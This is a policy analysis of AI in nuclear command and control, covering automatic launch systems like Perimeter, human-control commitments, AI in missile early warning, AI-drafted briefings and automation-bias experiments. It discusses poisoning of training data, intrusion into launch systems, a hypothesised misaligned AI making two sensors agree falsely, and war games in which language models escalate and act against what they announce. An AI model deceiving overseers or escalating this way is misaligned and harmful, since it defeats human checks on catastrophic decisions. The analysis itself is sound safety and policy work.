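|---|---|---|
| Joint text of 2022: human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing | Doubtful, since sensors assess the attack and missiles fire without crews | No |
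| Britain, 2022: "human political control" at all times | Doubtful, since the political leaders may be dead | No, unless switching it on counts |
| Lima, 2024: human control over the decision | Yes | No, unless switching it on counts |
| US section 1638: "positive human actions" in executing the leader's decision | Probably, if an officer launches the command rockets | No, unless switching it on counts |
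| UN resolution, 2025: AI must not "autonomously initiate decisions" | Yes | No, if the trigger counts as AI |
| Russia, 2026: a "decisive" human role | Yes | Unclear |

Whether the commitments forbid a system like Perimeter depends largely on whether switching it on counts as the decision to launch. A government could argue that it does, because the leaders who activate Perimeter have chosen to retaliate under certain conditions, much as a British prime minister does in a letter to a submarine commander. But a commander who opens the letter can still judge whether Britain has been destroyed, whereas nobody makes that judgement with an automatic trigger, and its sensors could be wrong. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia. If activation counted as the decision, the commitments would also forbid almost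 nothing, because a human switches on every automatic system at some point.

Limiting a ban to AI leaves another gap. Perimeter follows fixed rules, whereas most modern AI learns from data. The US Senate committee's draft ban for 2027 covers only AI, so it might not apply to a trigger that compares a few sensor readings with preset limits. The joint text and the Lima sentence are not limited to AI.

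### The case for automatic retaliation

The oldest argument for automating launch is that an enemy might otherwise hope to escape retaliation by killing the few people who can order it. A system that would retaliate anyway removes that hope, but only if the enemy knows the system exists. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, which makes little sense if the system's only purpose was to deter the United States.

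WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a different explanation that Yarynich and another Soviet source gave Thompson. They said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own "hotheads". A leader who is sure of retaliation can wait when a warning arrives instead of launching before the missiles land. This is the best argument for such a system, because the system would ease the time pressure that makes a false warning so dangerous. Perimeter also waits for actual explosions, which are harder to mistake than radar tracks.

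Still, missile submarines offer much the same assurance without letting a machine launch. A state can also authorize commanders in advance to launch. Blair writes that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and could use it if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Advance authority keeps a human in the decision but increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

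In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for automatic launch because warning time is shrinking. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, far sooner than a ballistic missile. Cruise missiles that radar can barely detect might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed an attack.

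They considered four responses:

- building forces that could survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains;
- striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent;
- placing American missiles close enough to give rivals equally little time, in the hope of pushing them into arms control;
- an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the President had approved in advance, and direct the launch.

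Lowther and McGiffin stressed that the AI system would go further than Perimeter, since it would choose a response from "its own assessment of the inbound threat". That is also its main weakness, because the system could start a nuclear war over missiles that did not exist, whereas Perimeter needs explosions and a broken link to the leadership. Launching sooner would save weapons that the first strike might destroy, but it would not save anyone from warheads already on their way. Mobile missiles and submarines also keep weapons safe from a first strike, without requiring a decision in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on such forces means accepting many American deaths before responding. But their AI system would prevent those deaths only by deterring the attack, which forces that can survive a first strike would also do.

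The proposal drew quick criticism. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described it as giving AI control of the launch button, and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". But Lowther and McGiffin had been fairly tentative. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a nuclear command system, unlike a program learning to play Go, could not learn by repetition. They also wrote that the choice of option was not their primary concern, so long as the United States dealt with the loss of time.

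### Automation as a threat

*Delegating Destruction*, by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, warns of a more aggressive use of automation. A threat to attack a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The paper compares such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who gives the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer will not take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

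They tested the idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, the threat is an ordinary order to the Russian military. In the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically when its warning systems detect NATO's move. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

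In the first study, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. The second study left out the sentence stating outright whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but they were not significantly more willing to back down.

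The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of a strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, but they were nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain of their estimate because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters.

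About two thirds of the MPs' reaction to the automated threat came from the explicit mention of using nuclear weapons rather than from automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports the MPs' answers to a vaguer threat that did not mention using nuclear weapons. Compared with that threat, an ordinary nuclear threat moved them 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and an automated one moved them 0.56 points.

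The study also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing an opponent that the system is on. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it, but a real government would have to consider that Putin might be bluffing. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), their August summary of the research, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state is unlikely to share the code that would prove its claim and has a reason to bluff if bluffing works. They argue that a reasonable chance that the system is real might be enough to make an opponent back down, but the experiments did not vary that chance. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". MPs answering a questionnaire also risk nothing by backing down, whereas a real cabinet would be abandoning an ally.

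### Whether anyone wanted what the promises give up

One view is that the promises require no sacrifice, because no government wants a machine to make this decision. A good deal of evidence supports this. By Surikov's account, Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger at the height of the Cold War. Even enthusiasts for AI tend not to support automatic launch. In the *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington think tank CSIS, a speaker who thought AI appropriate for "just about the entire NC3 system" made an exception for releasing weapons automatically without human supervision.

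However, American experts work for a country with many submarines and a long line of presidential successors. A state with a few missiles and one leader might reasonably fear that a single strike would destroy its ability to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz think that this fear, or the prospect of rapid defeat in a conventional war, could tempt a government to automate. The states most tempted are probably those that have made the weakest promises. North Korea seems to fit these conditions best, and it has promised nothing. Pakistan also faces a stronger conventional opponent, and its support for the principle falls short of a promise.

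The commitments could matter most in a future crisis for the states that have made them, if they influence what those states build beforehand. An automatic launch system takes years to design and test, so a government that has kept its commitment in peacetime won't have one to switch on when it starts losing a war. This helps less with Russia, which may already have such a system.

A promise could also make it more damaging for a leader to use automation to threaten others. The threat works only if the target hears about it, so the leader would have to break the promise in public. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, written into each country's law, and advance warnings of sanctions against anyone who builds an automatic launch system. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. A secret system built for retaliation would be much easier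 to hide than one used to make public threats.

### When nobody has delegated anything

A promise not to give launch authority to a machine restrains only the government that makes it. It would not stop an AI, or people using one, from breaking into a command system and sending an order that no leader had given. Protection against that has to come from codes, rules that require two people to act together, and isolated networks.

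Codes prevent a launch by anyone who does not have them. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes themselves and did not need any from their presidents to carry out an attack, contrary to a widespread belief. Imitating a president would therefore not be enough to launch anything, but the protection depends heavily on the command centres that hold the codes. Two-person rules help because an intruder who deceived or replaced one officer would still need the other. Both kinds of control are strongest when people check an order against something that no computer can alter, such as a code on paper in a safe.

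Isolating a network from the internet makes intrusion harder but not impossible. Schwartz and Horowitz cite as proof Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Governments might well attempt such intrusions, since in war games that Schwartz and Horowitz also cite, many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. Adding modern AI could create more weaknesses to exploit. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, warns that large models are opaque and vulnerable to cyberattack.

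Delegating launch authority to a machine also makes that authority easier for someone else to seize. Before the General Staff activates Perimeter, an intruder at the radio station would lack part of the codes. Afterwards, the station has the codes it needs, and the missiles receiving its order fire without a crew that could question it. A government that keeps its promise not to automate launch also keeps some of its best protection against intruders, because people still hold the codes and carry out the final steps.

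The commitments do little to require that protection. A government that lets an intruder take over has arguably failed to "maintain" human control, but the commitments do not specify what it must do to prevent this. Section 1638 of the American defense act comes closest because it covers the validation of launch messages, but it seems to address AI that the United States itself brings into the system, not an adversary's AI trying to break in.

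## AI in early warning

Launch codes and paired keys do not protect against a false warning. Early warning is also where militaries have the most obvious reasons to use AI, because they must sort a great deal of data in very little time.

### From sensor data to a warning of attack

An instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011 gives a fairly detailed account of American missile warning. Strategic Command later released a redacted version to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. Newer equipment has probably replaced some of what the instruction describes, but Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, thinks the main features of the design are as relevant as they were in 2011.

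The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using details such as location and direction of flight to determine whether the event threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centers, by voice or directly between computers. The commander of NORAD then validates and assesses the event and warns the American and Canadian governments.

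The first two tasks do not establish why someone launched the missile. The instruction counts any missile that could threaten North America as a threat, so a missile fired by accident would get the same label as the first missile of an attack. Someone has to know the political and military situation to judge whether incoming missiles are an attack, and Agahi points out that AI systems may lack that knowledge.

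Machines already do much of the work that comes before a launch decision. Under the instruction, either a sensor system or its operator can send the first report. The network carries each report over two routes, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one built to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy when it arrives. Automating that step is sensible, but it means software already determines some of what officers never see.

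The instruction also states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders can only adjust the balance between missing real events and reporting false ones, and the balance they choose depends on the purpose of the warning. For missile attacks on troops in a particular region, they chose speed and accepted more false reports, because taking shelter unnecessarily does soldiers little harm. When Iran fired missiles at Al-Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025, the warning gave people there time to take cover, according to Schiess (2026), in *FY27 National Security Space Programs*. For an attack on North America, to which the President might respond with nuclear weapons, the instruction requires "unambiguous" information.

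### What is in use and what is planned

The largest change under way is FORGE, a new ground system that processes data from the US Space Force's warning satellites. In September 2025 a squadron in Colorado accepted its new processing software for operational use. In its announcement, Space Operations Command described the software as faster, more accurate and "more automated", but did not call it AI. The center that first received FORGE deals with regional launches. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders reports that officials said FORGE would also support the squadron with the "no-fail" national mission by early 2027.

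The military needs more automation partly because it will have many more satellites. For decades it relied on a few large ones in high orbits. In September 2026, it retired the last two satellites of a design that first flew in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Pentagon plans to add constellations in lower orbits, and the old ground system cannot process that much data.

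Most of what officials explicitly call AI is still at the planning stage.

| System | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, first squadron | Process infrared data from satellites | In use since September 2025; not described as AI |
| FORGE, national warning squadron | Do the same for the national mission | Due by early 2027 |
| FORGE with radar data | Combine ground radars with satellites | Planned, no public date |
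| Northrop Grumman's track filter | Use machine learning to reject false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Merge sensor data and intelligence into scored alerts | Proposals due in September 2026 |
| Golden Dome missile defense | Combine tracking and interceptors with AI | Demonstration of space-based interceptors due by 2028 |

Of these systems, the Synthesis Engine is the most ambitious warning tool. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants it to merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds, and preferably two, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The alerts could go to an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process. Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense, would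 also depend on AI. Space Systems Command says the military "must" integrate AI with its interceptors and space-based tracking.

Both projects are for missile defense rather than nuclear command, but missile defense is still the most likely way for AI to enter nuclear warning, because some of the same sensors serve both. The 2011 instruction gives the upgraded warning radars two equal tasks, assessing an attack and supplying tracks to missile defenses. A missile defense crew that acts on a false track wastes an interceptor at most, so it can reasonably accept more automation than a nuclear commander should. But once the software exists and works well, it will be hard to justify withholding its results from the officers who advise the President.

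It is unclear how far AI is already used in early warning. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission (quoted by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, promised to "aggressively operationalize" both technologies. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, though they mention its use in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. These statements are compatible, since Strategic Command analyses a great deal of data unrelated to missile warning.

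Much less is public about China and Russia. In written testimony to a House committee, Gebara (2026) described a Chinese "policy shift" toward launch on warning, which would give China a strong reason to want faster analysis. Some Chinese experts are wary of using AI in nuclear control systems. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a scholar in Shanghai, who argues that opaque AI in these systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. The Soviet Union already had a partly automated warning system in 1983, when the duty officer Stanislav Petrov doubted its report of an American attack. Russia seems to have said little about AI in its current system.

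### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

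99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent.

Detecting every attack would barely change this figure, but cutting false alarms to 1 day in 100,000 would raise it to about 50 per cent. For a leader deciding whether to believe an alarm, software that removes false alarms is far more useful than software that detects a few more launches.

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the daily chance rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, the same alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. Officers are right to take the crisis into account, but a glitch they would normally dismiss could then convince them that an attack is under way. Jamming or unusual missile movements might also raise the false alarm rate. If it rose tenfold, the figure would fall to about 50 per cent.

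This matters for "confidence-scored" alerts like the one in the earlier example, where software labelled forty tracks as warheads with 97 per cent confidence. That figure could mean only that the signals closely resembled warheads, without allowing for how rarely anyone attacks. An officer could easily take it as the probability of an attack.

It would also be hard to show that new software was as good as the system in the example, which gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Testers would have to run the software for about 82 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that its true rate was no higher. They could replay old recordings much faster than real time, but the satellites that the Space Force has just retired were in service for only 56 years, so their recordings could not cover the 82 years needed.

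### When two sensors share software

Checking infrared satellites against radars, which specialists call dual phenomenology, protects against false alarms only if the two are rarely wrong at the same time. As an illustration, if each gave a false reading on one occasion in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one occasion in a million.

Now suppose that shared AI processing gives the errors a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always occur together. If *p* is the chance of an error in one sensor and *r* is the correlation, the chance that both err is

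*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0001.

Both sensors are now wrong at the same time about once in 10,000 occasions, a hundred times as often as before, although neither has become less reliable. Better software for each sensor might not make up for this. If AI made each one ten times as reliable but left the correlation at 0.1, they would both be wrong about once in 100,000 occasions, which is still ten times as often as at the start.

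Errors in satellite and radar warnings could become correlated in several ordinary ways. Flawed training data might cause the software to misread both kinds of signal, or a bad update might affect both. A program that already has the satellite result as an input might also classify a doubtful radar echo as confirmation.

FORGE could create this problem, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who oversees the Space Force's warning ground systems, complained to Sodders that data used to be "stovepiped", or kept in separate systems. FORGE will process it all centrally, and officials want to add data from the ground radars. Separate systems are inefficient, but they help keep an error in one from affecting the others. Central processing need not remove that safeguard if the radar crews still interpret their own data and report separately, and the officials did not suggest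 that they would stop. In Medeiros's example, a satellite detects something and operators compare it with radar data, which officers ought to be doing anyway.

In some attacks, radar may be unable to confirm a satellite warning. Guillot (2026), in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, warned that Russia's Sarmat missile is designed to be able to approach from the south, where it might evade the older radars. Whiting described a similar Chinese weapon. The officers on duty would then see a launch on infrared but nothing on radar, as they would in a satellite false alarm. If they learn to act on infrared alone because they fear such weapons, they also give up the radar check in every other case.

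### Scarce data, new weapons and tampering

American sensors tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, according to Whiting, or about 16 a day. That is plenty of data for training software to recognise a missile. But none of those launches was a nuclear attack on the United States, so the software would have to learn what such an attack looks like from simulations, which include only what their designers thought of. Su and colleagues note a wider shortage of data on nuclear crises, because there have been few of them.

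New weapons make old training data less useful. A model trained on ordinary ballistic missiles has processed few or no examples of gliding hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre and appear dimmer to sensors. It might reject one as noise or assign it to the wrong class with high confidence. Guillot reported that China has begun to field an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead that could reach Alaska. Software could identify that type of missile perfectly and still be unable to determine whether a given one was nuclear, because sensors cannot detect the difference.

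An adversary could also corrupt the training data. Su and colleagues warn that this could skew a system's output, and that the fault would be hard to find because AI is opaque. The obvious aim would be to hide a real attack, but someone who wanted to provoke a war could try to trigger a false warning.

A misaligned AI in the processing shared by both sensors would be more dangerous than an accidental error. The calculation above assumes that the two sensors sometimes fail together by chance. An AI that controlled the output of both could make them agree whenever it suited its aims, and the second sensor would give no protection. During a crisis, it might only have to classify a test as an attack, without forging a code or inventing a launch. People with access to the raw data could still catch this if they had a reason to look and enough time.

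Reducing false alarms tends to make missed attacks more common. The United States could survive a missed attack better than most countries because it has submarines. A country with a small and vulnerable force might prefer software that reports anything suspicious. Su and colleagues suggest that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to adopt more AI.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

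The main argument for using AI in early warning is that faster analysis leaves more time to think. The time saved depends on what causes the delay. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, so faster software can save only seconds at that stage. Most of the delay is the ten-minute wait for radar.

New satellites could shorten that wait. Existing satellites detect a missile mainly while its engine is burning, but the new ones, in lower orbits, should be able to track it afterwards. People could not keep up with the data from so many satellites, so it would have to be processed automatically. If this confirmed an attack after five minutes instead of ten, the President would have about eighteen minutes instead of thirteen in the timetable for a land-based attack. But the new satellites also rely on infrared and send their data through the same ground system as the existing ones, so their confirmation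 would be weaker evidence than a radar's.

AI could also catch false alarms, and the arithmetic above suggests this is where it could do the most good. Agahi describes three ways to do this. Northrop Grumman's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is really a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor. A cautious government could use such software only to cast doubt on alarms, never to raise confidence in them. It would keep much of the benefit, and the main risk would be missing a real attack.

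Leaders might not get the extra minutes. Kimball argues that AI could lead militaries to operate faster, leaving less room for human oversight. Commanders might cut the time for checking because the software seems reliable. A government might also adopt launch on warning because AI had made its analysis fast enough, which would create the time pressure that AI was supposed to reduce.

### Which commitments cover warning

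The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep humans involved in "informing" a decision. In principle this covers early warning, since a warning of attack is the clearest example of information a leader would act on. The American promise of a human in the loop is the strictest. If the military used the Synthesis Engine for nuclear warning, only the version with an analyst in the loop would clearly satisfy that promise. Russia's statement about the whole "field of nuclear weapons" may also cover early warning, and the non-binding UN resolution does cover it.

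The Lima statement covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, so China could fully automate its assessment of an attack without violating the statement.

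## AI-generated advice to decision-makers

When a leader receives a warning or bad news from a war, software increasingly helps to interpret it and suggest a response. Programs that summarise information, predict an opponent's moves or propose options to decision-makers are usually called decision support. They can influence a leader for weeks before a crisis peaks, and their output is harder to check than a missile warning because radar cannot detect an opponent's intentions.

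### How a briefing can shape a decision

Suppose that two nuclear-armed states have been fighting a conventional war for three weeks. Overnight, one of them moves twelve mobile missile launchers out of their base. Officers on the other side have thousands of new reports and must brief their president in an hour, so they ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft the briefing. Such tasks are realistic. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists predicting patterns and generating courses of action among the tasks that military software can already help with.

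The model first selects the facts. It includes the launchers and an intercepted order to raise readiness. Everything in the draft is true, but it omits an older report that the same brigade leaves its base whenever it fears an air raid.

Next, the model estimates what the opponent intends. Say that the chance of a nuclear strike being in preparation was 5 per cent before the launchers moved. Launchers would leave their base in 90 per cent of cases where a strike was coming, but also in 30 per cent of cases where it wasn't, because a frightened army hides its missiles. The chance of a strike is now

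0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14 per cent.

Without the older report, the model might use 3 per cent instead of 30 for the chance that launchers move for innocent reasons. Its estimate of the probability of an attack would then rise to about 61 per cent, making an unlikely attack look probable.

The draft then ranks three responses: bombing the launchers with conventional weapons, destroying them with a small nuclear weapon, and waiting. The nuclear strike comes first if the model ranks them by the chance of destroying all twelve launchers, but waiting probably comes first if it ranks them by the chance that no nuclear weapon explodes anywhere. Whoever chose the measure, perhaps a contractor years earlier, largely determined the ranking, but the president sees only the result.

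The list also omits options such as phoning the other leader or pausing the air raids that may have frightened the brigade. A president can ask for an unlisted option, but has to think of it first. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions".

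Finally, the draft puts time pressure on the decision by stating that the launchers will be out of reach in forty minutes. That may be correct, but it is a deadline for hitting the launchers, not for deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The pressure discourages decision-makers from asking what this brigade did last time, the one question that would have helped.

If a president orders a nuclear strike after reading a slanted AI-written briefing, a human has still made the decision, and every statement in the briefing may have been true. Human staff can slant a briefing in the same way, and sometimes do. However, a single model may draft briefings for many offices at once, so the general, the intelligence chief and the national security adviser could all have the same gap in their knowledge. When a person writes the briefing for one of them, the others may have read something different.

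### What military staffs use

In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to put leading American AI models "directly in the hands" of the Pentagon's three million personnel, at every level of classification. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which relays a CNN report, adds that the tools in use and their safety standards vary across the government.

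The best-known tool is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran, and got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The system reportedly ran partly on Anthropic's language model, Claude. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the dispute over its terms and turned to OpenAI.

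Much less is known about nuclear staffs. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would keep AI subordinate to human authority. Shanahan (2025) quotes him in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence at the time that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures.

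The rules on AI in nuclear command were already unclear in 2025. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the Pentagon had "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on the subject. The White House framework of 2024, which restricted such uses, was still in force, so Wolfsthal presumably meant that the Pentagon had not turned it into instructions for its own staff.

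Shanahan worries more about AI outside the nuclear system than inside it. An analyst who uses a language model to describe a conventional battle helps shape what the president believes about the enemy, and the president may never learn that AI was involved. He considered even the most advanced models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have since improved a great deal, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity.

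An incident in spring 2026 fits his concern well. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response, according to CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. The model had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post reports that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when the mistake came to light.

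One of CNN's anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, and boarding a ship is far short of using nuclear weapons. But a chatbot's mistake in one analyst's work led to an armed operation, and nobody who read the report along the way caught it. The mistake was discovered in time, but in a situation where nobody had to act within half an hour.

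### How people treat a machine's advice

Much of the danger depends on how readily people accept software's recommendations. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a 2022 experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described some of these advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training.

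People were more likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Over-reliance on AI also resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. This is slightly worrying for a military that is giving AI to three million people at once, since many of them will know only a little about AI.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the civilians. These figures include rounds where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per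 cent for civilians.

The cadets also switched more often when they were told that the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they were told that it was still in training (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Relying on the description is sensible if it is accurate, but it would not help against a system that performed well in tests and badly in a crisis.

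Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. This probably exaggerates the distrust, because they counted everyone who did not switch answers. Judging by the total number of rounds, that seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. But distrust can be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the plane down.

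The results are encouraging for military training, but they are weak evidence about presidents. The cadets were volunteers with an average age of 22, and judging by their practice scores, they were already better at the task than the civilians, although Kahn and colleagues allowed for that in their estimates. More importantly, participants could see the aircraft and compare it with a guide. A president reading an estimate of the enemy's intentions has nothing similar to check it against. On the other hand, a president usually has more than ten seconds and several human advisers.

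The experiment also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed that something was missing. In the invented briefing, the harm came from a missing report. Better software might not help people notice such gaps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has read two hundred good briefings from the same model has little reason to check the next one closely.

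### How models behave in simulated crises

According to a second-hand account in Futurism, some commanders would welcome a tool that could draw on war-game results during a crisis. When researchers have had language models play such games, the models have tended to escalate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns, across seven kinds of crisis, from tests of an alliance to threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive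 one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

The models' actions often did not match their announcements. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model made concessions or withdrew; under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence.

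Deadlines made a large difference. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Payne describes a model that was passive in open-ended games but became "a calculated hawk" when it faced defeat by a deadline. The reversal is striking, though the exact percentages mean little because each model played only 12 games against its rivals.

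Payne summarises two earlier studies, both from 2024, with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models in both studies are now very old, and newer ones have also replaced the three that Payne used.

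There are several reasons not to read these results as predictions of what a model would advise in a real crisis:

- **The models were players.** Payne's models commanded a country and were trying to win. A staff officer would ask a model to summarise reports or compare options, which is a different task and may produce different behaviour.
- **The rules favoured conflict.** Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. Separating announcements from actions also invited bluffing, which real leaders do but which an adviser has no obvious reason to do towards its own side.
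- **Nothing was at stake.** A model may treat a fictional superpower as material for a strategy game, and the text it learned from contains plenty of those. It might be more cautious if it believed the crisis was real, or it might not recognise a real one.
- **Small changes had large effects.** If a deadline can reverse a model's results, so might the different instructions, data and additional training that a military would give it.

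The last of these makes the games a poor guide to any particular military system, but it also means that a test in calm conditions may be a poor guide to how the same system behaves in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) makes the related point that the difference between peacetime and crisis data makes it hard to ensure that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. In the invented briefing, the officers might well have mentioned the forty-minute limit when they asked for a draft. The games give some reason to think that this alone could have changed the advice.

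### Whether good information is enough

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything, recommending a strike or even being wrong. They therefore think it would not be enough for militaries to make their models more accurate and less aggressive, as the evidence above suggests they should.

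They argue that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a leader can be little more disturbed by a forecast of two million deaths than by one of a hundred thousand. They call this psychic numbing. Leaders under stress also concentrate on immediate goals, such as saving troops, and overlook remote consequences that are hard to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war. AI then adds more reports, images and interpretations than anyone can digest, and delivers them faster. In one of their examples, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack.

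The evidence for numbing comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. They read about a ground war against Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and without further American military deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill two million.

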